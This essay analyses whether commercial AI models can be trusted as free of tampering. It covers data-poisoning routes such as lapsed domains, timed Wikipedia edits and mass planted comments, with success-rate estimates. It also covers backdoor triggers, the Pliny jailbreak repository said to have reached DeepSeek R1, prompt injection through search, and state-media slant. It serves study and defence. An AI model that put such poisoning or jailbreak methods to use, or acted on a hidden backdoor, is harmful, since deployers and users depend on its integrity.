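# Can a commercial AI model trained on public data be trusted as uncompromised?

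## The argument that commercial models are vulnerable from the start

A commercial AI model is a general-purpose system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a company trains on a very large body of text and sells to a wide range of customers. Much of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Part of the later training depends on the judgements of people the company recruits through outside contractors. Armed forces and banks now use such models for serious work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon runs commercial models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified tasks.

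A defence ministry or bank that buys a commercial model rarely sees how the company made it. It has to decide whether someone hostile could have shaped the model's behaviour before delivery, whether anyone did, and what evidence would be good enough to go ahead. A bank may worry about faulty code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding model so that it writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software. In their scenario, set in 2028, banks and defence contractors deploy the faulty code for nine months before anyone notices. A defence ministry may worry about bad advice from a model like the one Miyazono describes in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, which turns dovish or unreliable whenever someone mentions a particular city.

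Both cases are hypothetical. But some researchers argue that the way companies make these models rules them out for military use, even if no one has found a case of sabotage. Their argument depends on who has access to a model while it is being made, so this section first describes the stages of training.

### From web crawl to release

The developer begins by collecting text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), other public datasets, private datasets from unnamed third parties, and pages gathered by OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. The text came to more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where the public can upload code and datasets.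 Anyone who can put up a web page or a code repository is therefore a potential supplier at this stage.

The developer then filters the data with programs that delete duplicates, discard low-quality pages and screen for illegal material and personal information. An outsider can influence the result only by writing text that gets through these filters.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training itself. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a training program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This repeats across the whole corpus. Outsiders influence the model at this stage through the data they have supplied, and afterwards no single parameter corresponds to any single document. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions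 or follow instructions.

Everything after that is post-training. The developer first trains the model on examples of how a good assistant responds to requests. OpenAI and its vendors write some of this material, and the company worked with experienced professionals to produce samples of real office work. It also generated synthetic data with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and with some third-party models, so the people who shaped those models also influenced the new one.

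The model is then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and uses its scores to train the main model to give answers that people would like. A rater's choice therefore affects more than the answers being compared, because the reward model also scores many answers that nobody rated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

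Outside evaluators test some versions of the model before release. After release, customers use it, and some train it further on their own data. OpenAI may also train on what individuals type into ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and Anthropic may train on its users' conversations if they have agreed or have sent in feedback.

These stages give several openings for data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The change may be general, such as a political slant or a loss of skill. It may also be a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker has chosen and that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. In Miyazono's example, the name of the city is the trigger and the sudden dovishness is the backdoor behaviour. With any other city, the model would behave normally.

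Two more terms, provenance and traceability, concern defence. Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and who handled it. The definition in the *provenance* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, covers the origin, ownership and changes of a system and its data, and may include the personnel and processes that made the changes. Traceability is the ability to follow every part of a finished system back to its source and maker, which requires a full provenance record. If a manufacturer of aircraft brakes learns that one batch of steel was bad, traceability lets it find each brake that contains the steel.

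### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make the case that commercial models lack this kind of traceability and that the lack matters for war. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and Sarah Myers West a researcher at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies; Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation. Most of their paper concerns another danger, that personal data inside commercial models will help armed forces and their adversaries to surveil and target people. The argument about tampering occupies one short section. Step by step it runs as follows:

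1. Adversaries can place material in the web-scale datasets on which companies train commercial models.
2. People who create, curate or rate data, or who build the infrastructure for training, can introduce flaws, on purpose or by accident.
3. Commercial developers cannot trace a finished model back to all of that data and labour.
4. Military and safety-critical systems require such traceability, because a guarantee that nobody has compromised any part of the development depends on it.
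5. So nobody can give commercial models the security guarantee that military systems need, and separate military models may be necessary.

The premise about web data is the least controversial. Khlaaf and colleagues base it on earlier research into practical ways of getting malicious examples into web-scale datasets, and Vassilev, in slides for NIST, also calls large-scale poisoning feasible. The premise covers only whether attackers can get such examples into the training data, not how often a planted page changes the finished model.

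The premise about people is broader than it may seem. It includes anyone with access to the training systems, as well as contractors who score answers dishonestly during RLHF, either to make the model worse in general or to damage it on a chosen subject. One attack that Khlaaf and colleagues mention, data ordering, needs no hostile document, since the attacker only changes the order in which the model is trained on ordinary examples. The premise also includes raters who are merely careless. Careless rating can make a model worse, but it gives no adversary control, so it supports the argument about fitness for use better than the argument about sabotage.

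Khlaaf and colleagues cite known attacks as symptoms of the lack of traceability, but do not examine any particular company's records. Newer evidence mostly supports them, at least as far as outsiders can see. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and AIAL, a lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab found no summary for 46 models that it thinks the law covers. Among the published summaries, GPT-6 Astra's gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Fable 5.1's and Mythos 5.1's get a C and a D+. Vague entries explain these marks. For example, Anthropic writes only that its private datasets from third parties cover "diverse domains and content types", from which a buyer could not identify a single supplier.

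Still, a company that publishes a thin summary may keep detailed records. OpenAI may know exactly which vendor wrote which example answer and decline to publish it. The grades therefore don't directly test the premise stated by Khlaaf and colleagues, which concerns the development process rather than disclosure. But even perfect internal records would be limited for pages from the open web, because a crawler can log a page's address and date without learning who wrote it or why. The grades also show that secrecy is partly a choice, since Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored an A and an A+.

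The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which turns a gap in the records into a reason to reject the product. The premise comes from safety engineering, where it is a normal requirement, and the Pentagon has endorsed a version of it. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* notes that the department's AI ethics principles stress the traceability of data, though the principles are voluntary and the department has left itself ways to avoid following them.

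A complete traceability record would show the buyer who wrote each document and who rated each answer, but not whether those people were honest. It would make an investigation possible. If the developer learned that a supplier had been working for a foreign service, it could find everything the supplier had touched and train again without it. The premise is therefore plausible if it means that traceability is one necessary part of a guarantee, but much too strong if it means that traceability is enough. Khlaaf has since given a similar role to outside inspection, describing independent assessment as what guarantees an uncompromised pipeline in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, which followed Pentagon contracts for four commercial model developers. In AI Now Institute's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*,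 Khlaaf also objects to relying on the companies' own forecasts of what their products might do wrong.

Khlaaf and colleagues write that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems from commercial models, and they recommend that policymakers assess whether military-only models can be built without commercial sources. The AI Now Institute's announcement of the paper, *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* (2024), states more firmly that separate systems "will be necessary".

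They also concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate and could still leak training data. Inaccuracy comes with the underlying technology of deep neural networks. Leaks are possible because an adversary who can observe a model's outputs can sometimes reconstruct parts of its training data, which for a military model might be secret. Neither problem is a form of poisoning, so the concession does not weaken the premises about tampering, but it does reduce what a ministry would gain by paying for its own model. The premise about people also applies to military models, because somebody has to select and label the data, although a ministry can at least vet these workers and record what each of them did.

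### What "uncompromised" can mean

People who disagree about this argument are often answering different questions, because "uncompromised" has three senses that come apart.

The first is clean data, meaning that nothing the developer trained on was hostile. The premises about web data and about people both bear directly on this, since ratings and example answers are also data. Clean data is almost impossible to achieve for a model trained on trillions of tokens from the open web, because no developer could read the corpus and the web contains plenty of text written by people who wish somebody harm. If a buyer insists on clean data, the argument of *Mind the Gap* succeeds almost at once, but a model's failure to meet that standard is weak evidence of how it will act.

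Most buyers care about clean behaviour, meaning that the finished model contains no behaviour an attacker chose. A model can have clean behaviour despite dirty data, because a filter may have caught the planted page or training on it may have had no effect. The data-ordering attack shows that a model can also be corrupted using clean data. The first two premises establish that someone had an opportunity to corrupt the model's behaviour. Showing that the model was corrupted also requires experimental results on how much poison it takes and how much of the effect later training removes. The five steps do not include such evidence, though Banerjee and Aarne cite the best-known figure, that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

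The remaining sense, adequate assurance, means having enough evidence of integrity for a stated use. It depends on what the buyer knows, so even a sound model can lack it. The premises about traceability and the needs of critical systems concern this sense, and they would hold even if no adversary had ever tried to poison anything.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety engineers start with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. They then assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. On the scale of safety integrity levels, which the paper gives as an example, a safety function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and 0.001%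 to 0.01% at the highest. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies offer general test scores when a defence buyer needs evidence about one application.

That framework fits accidents better than sabotage. A failure rate of 0.01% is meaningful when the conditions that cause failure arise more or less by chance. An attacker with a backdoor decides when the trigger appears, so a model could pass millions of ordinary trials and then fail at a critical moment. To guard against tampering, a buyer needs evidence about how the model was made or what is inside it, in addition to a good record in use. This is a reason to take the traceability premise seriously, even if "guarantee" is too strong a word.

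The answer under each of the three senses also depends on the buyer. A bank that uses a model to summarise internal memos, with an employee reading each summary, might accept modest evidence. A ministry that uses the same model to help select targets could reasonably reject it on the same evidence.

### Vulnerable, compromised and unverified

A model is vulnerable if an adversary could have tampered with it, compromised if an adversary did, and unverified if nobody can show whether one did. There is good evidence that nearly every commercial model is vulnerable in this sense.

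Evidence that models are vulnerable is different from evidence that a particular model has been compromised. Banerjee and Aarne report one case of compromise from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The text later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and gave users a way past its safety guardrails. This case shows poisoning working outside the laboratory, but it was the work of one person who then talked about it. A state service would keep quiet, and a dormant backdoor produces no symptoms, so the shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that there are few.

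The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" is not evidence that anyone poisoned Claude. Vincent traces the dispute to contract terms. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful purposes". Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company lost its challenge in September. The label can still be mistaken for a finding of tampering, and according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, it more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

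Readers might draw two conclusions from *Mind the Gap*. The weaker one is that nobody has shown commercial models to be sound to the standard that military systems require, and the five steps support it well. The stronger one is that a buyer should presume such a model compromised. As a belief about a particular model, that does not follow, because opportunity alone is little evidence of how many adversaries tried or how many succeeded.

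The strong conclusion makes more sense as a design rule. An engineer can treat a component as hostile without believing that it is, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage it could do. Banerjee and Aarne describe such an approach, called AI control, which relies on monitoring to detect and block malicious behaviour in use, since certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible. Under this rule, the buyer need not reject the model but must restrict what it can do unsupervised. For some military tasks, those restrictions might leave too little of the benefit.

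There are several replies to Khlaaf and colleagues. One concerns what would be lost by going without commercial models. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits frontier models with "transformative potential" for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning, and observes that China's armed forces are looking to integrate them too. Banerjee and Aarne argue instead that layers of imperfect protection can substitute for a guarantee, and would combine secure infrastructure, audits of data and models, and control during use. A third reply relies on testing. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security tests. Buyers can also spread their risk over several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does. However, when Emil Michael, the under secretary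 in charge of research and engineering, explained that policy to Vincent, he cited how often the leading model changes and did not mention poisoning.

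## How outsiders' text reaches training data

*Mind the Gap* assumes that adversaries can place material in the datasets companies use to train their models. Much of the earlier research on data poisoning also took this for granted, measuring the damage an attacker could do if they already controlled some fraction of a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would get the material in, and found two cheap ways to do it.

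### Address lists and timed snapshots

One way is to exploit datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content itself. A collection of several hundred million captioned pictures is expensive to store and raises copyright and privacy problems, so its maintainers may publish only each picture's address and caption. Users then download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later. The list stays fixed, but a website's owner can change the picture at an address at any time. Even if the maintainers checked a picture when they compiled the list, a later user may receive a different one and have no way to tell.

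Websites also change owners. People rent domain names, and when a rental lapses, anyone can take over the domain and every address under it. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and calculated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

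People were also still downloading from these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each list, served only error messages, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The other way is through Wikipedia, which forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, which protects the site's readers, but a copy keeps any vandalism that was in an article when it was copied, even if someone corrects the article five minutes later. The copying takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. They made no edits themselves, but they calculated that well-timed malicious edits could have reached 6.5%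 of the articles in an English snapshot, allowing for how quickly editors revert bad edits. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They doubt that anyone would manage this much in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users.

After Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about the attack, six of the datasets began to include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Users can recompute the hash after downloading and discard any file that doesn't match. The researchers also added this check as an option to the most popular download tool. The check stops the attack completely, but it also discards pictures that websites have only resized or re-encoded, which they often do. When the researchers downloaded one dataset of 3.3 million pictures again after five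 years, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A user who required matching hashes would have lost two thirds of the dataset. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to allow time for trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

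Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already exploited this vulnerability by buying lapsed domains. They searched for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. In the one dataset for which they had the original pictures, they found a single match, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They also searched LAION-400M, examining a few thousand domains closely, and found nothing malicious there either.

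The address-list attack matters less for a language model than for an image model, because Common Crawl stores its own copies of pages, and a developer that trains on those copies gets the pages as they were when crawled. But hashes can't reveal that a page was already malicious when it was crawled, because the hash will match the malicious version. There is no trusted earlier copy to compare it with and there are no editors to revert it, and Carlini and colleagues concede that any decision about which domains to trust is ad hoc.

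### What happens to a planted comment

An attacker can put text on the open web without owning a website, because many sites let strangers leave comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. They took the idea from propaganda campaigns that use networks of automated accounts to spread a message as widely as possible, but their version targets web crawlers instead of people. They assumed that the attacker has no access to a developer's systems and doesn't know which pages the developer will collect.

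The comment reaches the training data only if the page has a comment section, the comment stays intact when software reduces the page to plain text, and the page passes the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues measured each condition separately.

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in stored copies of such pages with planted ones and ran a standard text extractor, which discards menus and other clutter. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time. Finally, they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Simple rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, an English-only filter let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters let through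 5.5% of the pages.

Multiplying the rates gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Banerjee and Aarne cite a backdoor experiment that used 250 planted documents. To get that many into the corpus at a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could make that many.

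The figure of 190,000 attempts overstates the attack's difficulty in one respect, because most of those attempts fail immediately on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would succeed about 4% of the time (71.9% of 5.5%) and would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Posting only on English pages would reduce the number further, since the language filter removes more than half of the pages that reach it.

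In other respects the estimate makes the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% counts pages on which software detected comments, but fewer than a quarter of those pages had a form that took posts without an account. Some sites also have moderators or defences against automated posting that don't show up in a stored copy of the page. The estimate begins with pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a real attacker would depend on the crawler returning before anyone deleted the comment. Commercial developers also have their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter than Dolma 3's. The true rate could easily be ten times lower. At that rate the attacker would have to post some 63,000 comments, which would be a lot for a hobbyist but feasible for a state.

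Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is of limited use because the 0.13% figure is for an attacker who comments on every page in the crawl that has a comment section.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the 250 documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words and consisted of a question and an answer. The documents in the backdoor experiment were longer and taught the model to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. That experiment therefore doesn't establish that 250 short comments, each posted under someone else's article, would be enough to change a model's behavior. Graf and colleagues did shift the preferences of small models with text in the style of their comments, but the smallest amount they tested was 0.001% of all training tokens, or about two million comments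 in a corpus of ten trillion tokens.

Some developers also have another model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which removes almost all gibberish poison. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents. In another test, they planted harmful answers together with a nonsense trigger. The content of the answers survived in 70% of cases but the trigger in only 6.7%, so the rewriting usually broke the link that the backdoor depended on. An attacker could instead use an ordinary word as the trigger, such as the city name in Miyazono's example, but the alternatives that Graf and colleagues tried did no better than nonsense.

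Plain claims survived rewriting much more often. When the planted text asserted that one company's products were better than a rival's, the claim survived 65.3% of the time. A paraphraser is supposed to keep a passage's meaning, and here the meaning is what the attacker wants to plant. Comments therefore look more promising for spreading an opinion than for installing a hidden switch.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get more comments past the public filters by revising them. They had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false claims, ran them through the filters, and let it revise them based on the results. Several rounds of revision did not make the comments significantly more likely to pass. A likely reason is that the filters score the whole page, so the wording of one comment makes little difference.

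Advertising failed as a way to get text into training data. An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of websites whose owners never see the advertisement in advance, but a simple crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the Common Crawl data, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but usually inside sealed frames that a text extractor can't read. None of the readable text came from an advertiser.

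The team tested posting only on private installations of WordPress, because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites and their users. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, and the team set its installations to allow anonymous comments. So the team has much better evidence on extraction and filtering than on whether a large campaign would get past the people who run websites.

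### Learned in training or found by search

When a chatbot repeats planted text, the model may have learned the text during training, or the chatbot may have found it by searching the web after the user asked a question. News reports often call both poisoning. A live search adds the pages it finds to the model's input but doesn't change the model's parameters, and the problem goes away when someone removes the page or switches search off. A ministry that runs a model on a closed network has little to fear from hostile search results on the public web, but it is still exposed to whatever the model learned in training.

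Text that an outsider posted publicly reportedly reached the training data of DeepSeek R1, in a case from 2025. The blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a public code repository in which Pliny had collected jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, for more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny found that a request referring to Pliny's work got R1 to drop its restrictions without an internet connection, and they concluded that R1 must have trained on the repository. Banerjee and Aarne present the case as an established attack, but their only source is this post, which the alleged attacker, Pliny, co-wrote.

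The missing connection is decent evidence against live search, but much weaker evidence about which text R1 had learned from. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes Pliny as having an almost cult following online, so R1 could have picked up the same associations from social media posts or discussions of the jailbreaks. The request may also have worked because R1's restrictions were weak. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare R1 with a version trained without the repository. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator offer no such comparison, no record of the training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. They do point out that participants in an online discussion in July 2024 had predicted a delay of about six months before planted text showed up in new models. That fits the release of R1 in January 2025, but the timing is only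 weak evidence that planted text caused R1's response.

R1 plausibly trained on the repository, because code repositories are a common source of training data. It is unproven that the repository caused the behaviour, or that anyone meant it to reach R1 in particular. This evidence is too weak to treat the case as poisoning outside the laboratory, as the previous section did.

A similar episode at about the same time shows how easily people confuse the two routes. Pliny announced a jailbreak of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some observers called it an example of poisoned training data. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched instructions that Pliny had planted on the internet months before. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material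 that a model will read while it works. He added that the same text would become data poisoning if a later model trained on it. Pliny openly claimed to have done this on purpose, and other people said they had reproduced the effect, but nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with Qwen itself.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed deliberately corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers say openly that they want to damage the models trained on it. No one has shown that the campaign has affected a commercial model, and the material would have to survive the same extraction and filtering as everything else. Because the campaign recruits in public, developers can also collect samples and write filters against them, an advantage they wouldn't have against an intelligence service.

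### The Pravda network

The most disputed case involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Their employer NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot.

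Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, writes that the chatbots gave 450 answers in total to three styles of prompt, and that 56 of those answers linked directly to Pravda articles. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* adds that the chatbots debunked the story in 48% of answers and gave no real response in 18%.

The evidence that the Pravda network was built to influence chatbots is only suggestive. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project had already warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than individual readers. The group inferred this from how the network operates. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives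 "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists in Moscow had thought of the idea, but not that the people behind the Pravda sites built them for that purpose.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test and reached a much less alarming conclusion. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. A site in the Pravda network was cited in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot, and four of those used the site to support a false claim.

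The choice of prompts explains much of the gap between 5% and 33%. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, five repeated very specific claims that appear only on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known false claims that reputable media had debunked. All 34 citations came in response to the first two groups. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which little reliable material exists. If a user asks about a supposed secret laboratory that only Pravda sites have written about, a search engine has no better source to return. Most users never ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding rules, which makes it hard to tell how NewsGuard classified borderline answers.

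Alyukov and colleagues have good grounds for saying that ordinary users will rarely see this material, but their case against deliberate manipulation as the explanation is less convincing. They expected that successful grooming, the popular term for planting text to influence chatbots, would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. But a sensible propagandist would target data voids, the subjects that other sources don't cover. An article in Lawfare describes how disinformation can exploit these gaps, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A campaign designed to exploit gaps would presumably be more selective.

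For a buyer worried about a model's integrity, it matters more that the dispute is mostly about live search. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves write that the network is infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". A link to a particular article suggests that the chatbot searched, since a model that had learned a claim in training would more often state it without a source. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, which can search, and NewsGuard's figures don't separate the effects of search from those of training. So the tests show that Pravda articles reached some answers, but not whether they changed any model.

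A later result also fits search better than training. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that 24% of answers failed to counter Pravda claims, either by repeating them or by giving a non-response. The March figures add up to 52% on the same measure. If the two rounds used comparable prompts, changes to search and filtering could explain such a quick fall more easily than retraining the models behind ten chatbots.

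Claims from the Pravda network might still reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources. Developers who exclude the Pravda domains may keep Wikipedia because they trust it, and so take in the claims anyway. DFRLab asks whether this affects training but does not demonstrate that it does.

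### State media in the corpus

The best evidence that outside text has changed models through training concerns state media, which governments produce mainly for human readers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied China in detail. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from these articles.

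Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect them.

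*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, another public corpus built from Common Crawl, and counted pages on the websites of state-backed outlets, from Russia's RT to the BBC. State media made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The match rate in CulturaX was 1.64%, but if only 12% of those matches come from official or news sites, those sites account for about 0.2% of that corpus as well. The two counts come from different corpora and define their sources differently, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that counting by website misses most of the copied text.

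State media have always been a small part of the English corpus. Li and colleagues put them at 0.36% of pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Within that share, outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. The sharpest change came after late 2024, when independent broadcasters began blocking crawlers and most controlled outlets did not. Part of the rise depends on labels, because the researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the agency that runs Voice of America moved from "independent" to "controlled". With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Publishers who keep their work out of AI training therefore increase the share of the remaining text that comes from governments willing to supply theirs.

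Smaller languages are much more exposed to state media. State outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the corpus and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 1.0% of the Russian ones, because there is plenty of other text in Russian. Controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of the state-media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian. A ministry that wants a model to read or translate Uyghur might be relying on a corpus that one government has contributed to heavily.

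Companies don't publish their full training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in commercial models. They chose 20-word phrases typical of the Chinese state articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and the rates were substantially higher when the researchers repeated them on newer models. A model is very unlikely to complete a distinctive passage so exactly without having seen it, so this is good evidence that the text entered through training.

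To measure the effect, Waight and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. This comparison separates the effect of the government's scripts from that of the general tone of writing in Chinese. The experiment is limited because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, which probably made it easier to shift, and because the extra documents came all at once instead of being scattered through trillions of tokens.

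The evidence for commercial models is more indirect. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models described governments more favourably where those governments controlled the media more tightly. Both patterns are correlations, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. They argue that the influence of state media on training data best explains all six together.

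State media can also influence a chatbot through live search. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and gave them a country's state media as search results. The models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for outlets that publish in English for foreign audiences.

No one has shown that the Chinese government wrote any of this material to influence AI. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been an indirect, unintended effect of censoring critics and flooding the web with approved text. This case is awkward for a buyer because a corpus full of government scripts isn't clean, yet the resulting slant isn't a backdoor and may not be behaviour that any attacker chose. The slant also appears whenever someone asks about the right subject in the right language, so it is far easier to find than a hidden trigger. Waight and colleagues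 worry mainly about the future, because governments that control their media now have a reason to influence AI deliberately.

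## How much poison is needed and what later training removes

Planted text that reaches a training corpus still has to change the model, and the change has to survive the rest of the training. Researchers used to express how much text an attacker needs as a percentage of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training tokens. GPT-6 Astra's corpus exceeds ten trillion tokens, and 0.1% of ten trillion is ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,700 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, they would have to plant more text every time developers enlarged the corpus, and the largest commercial models would be the safest.

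### A fixed number of documents

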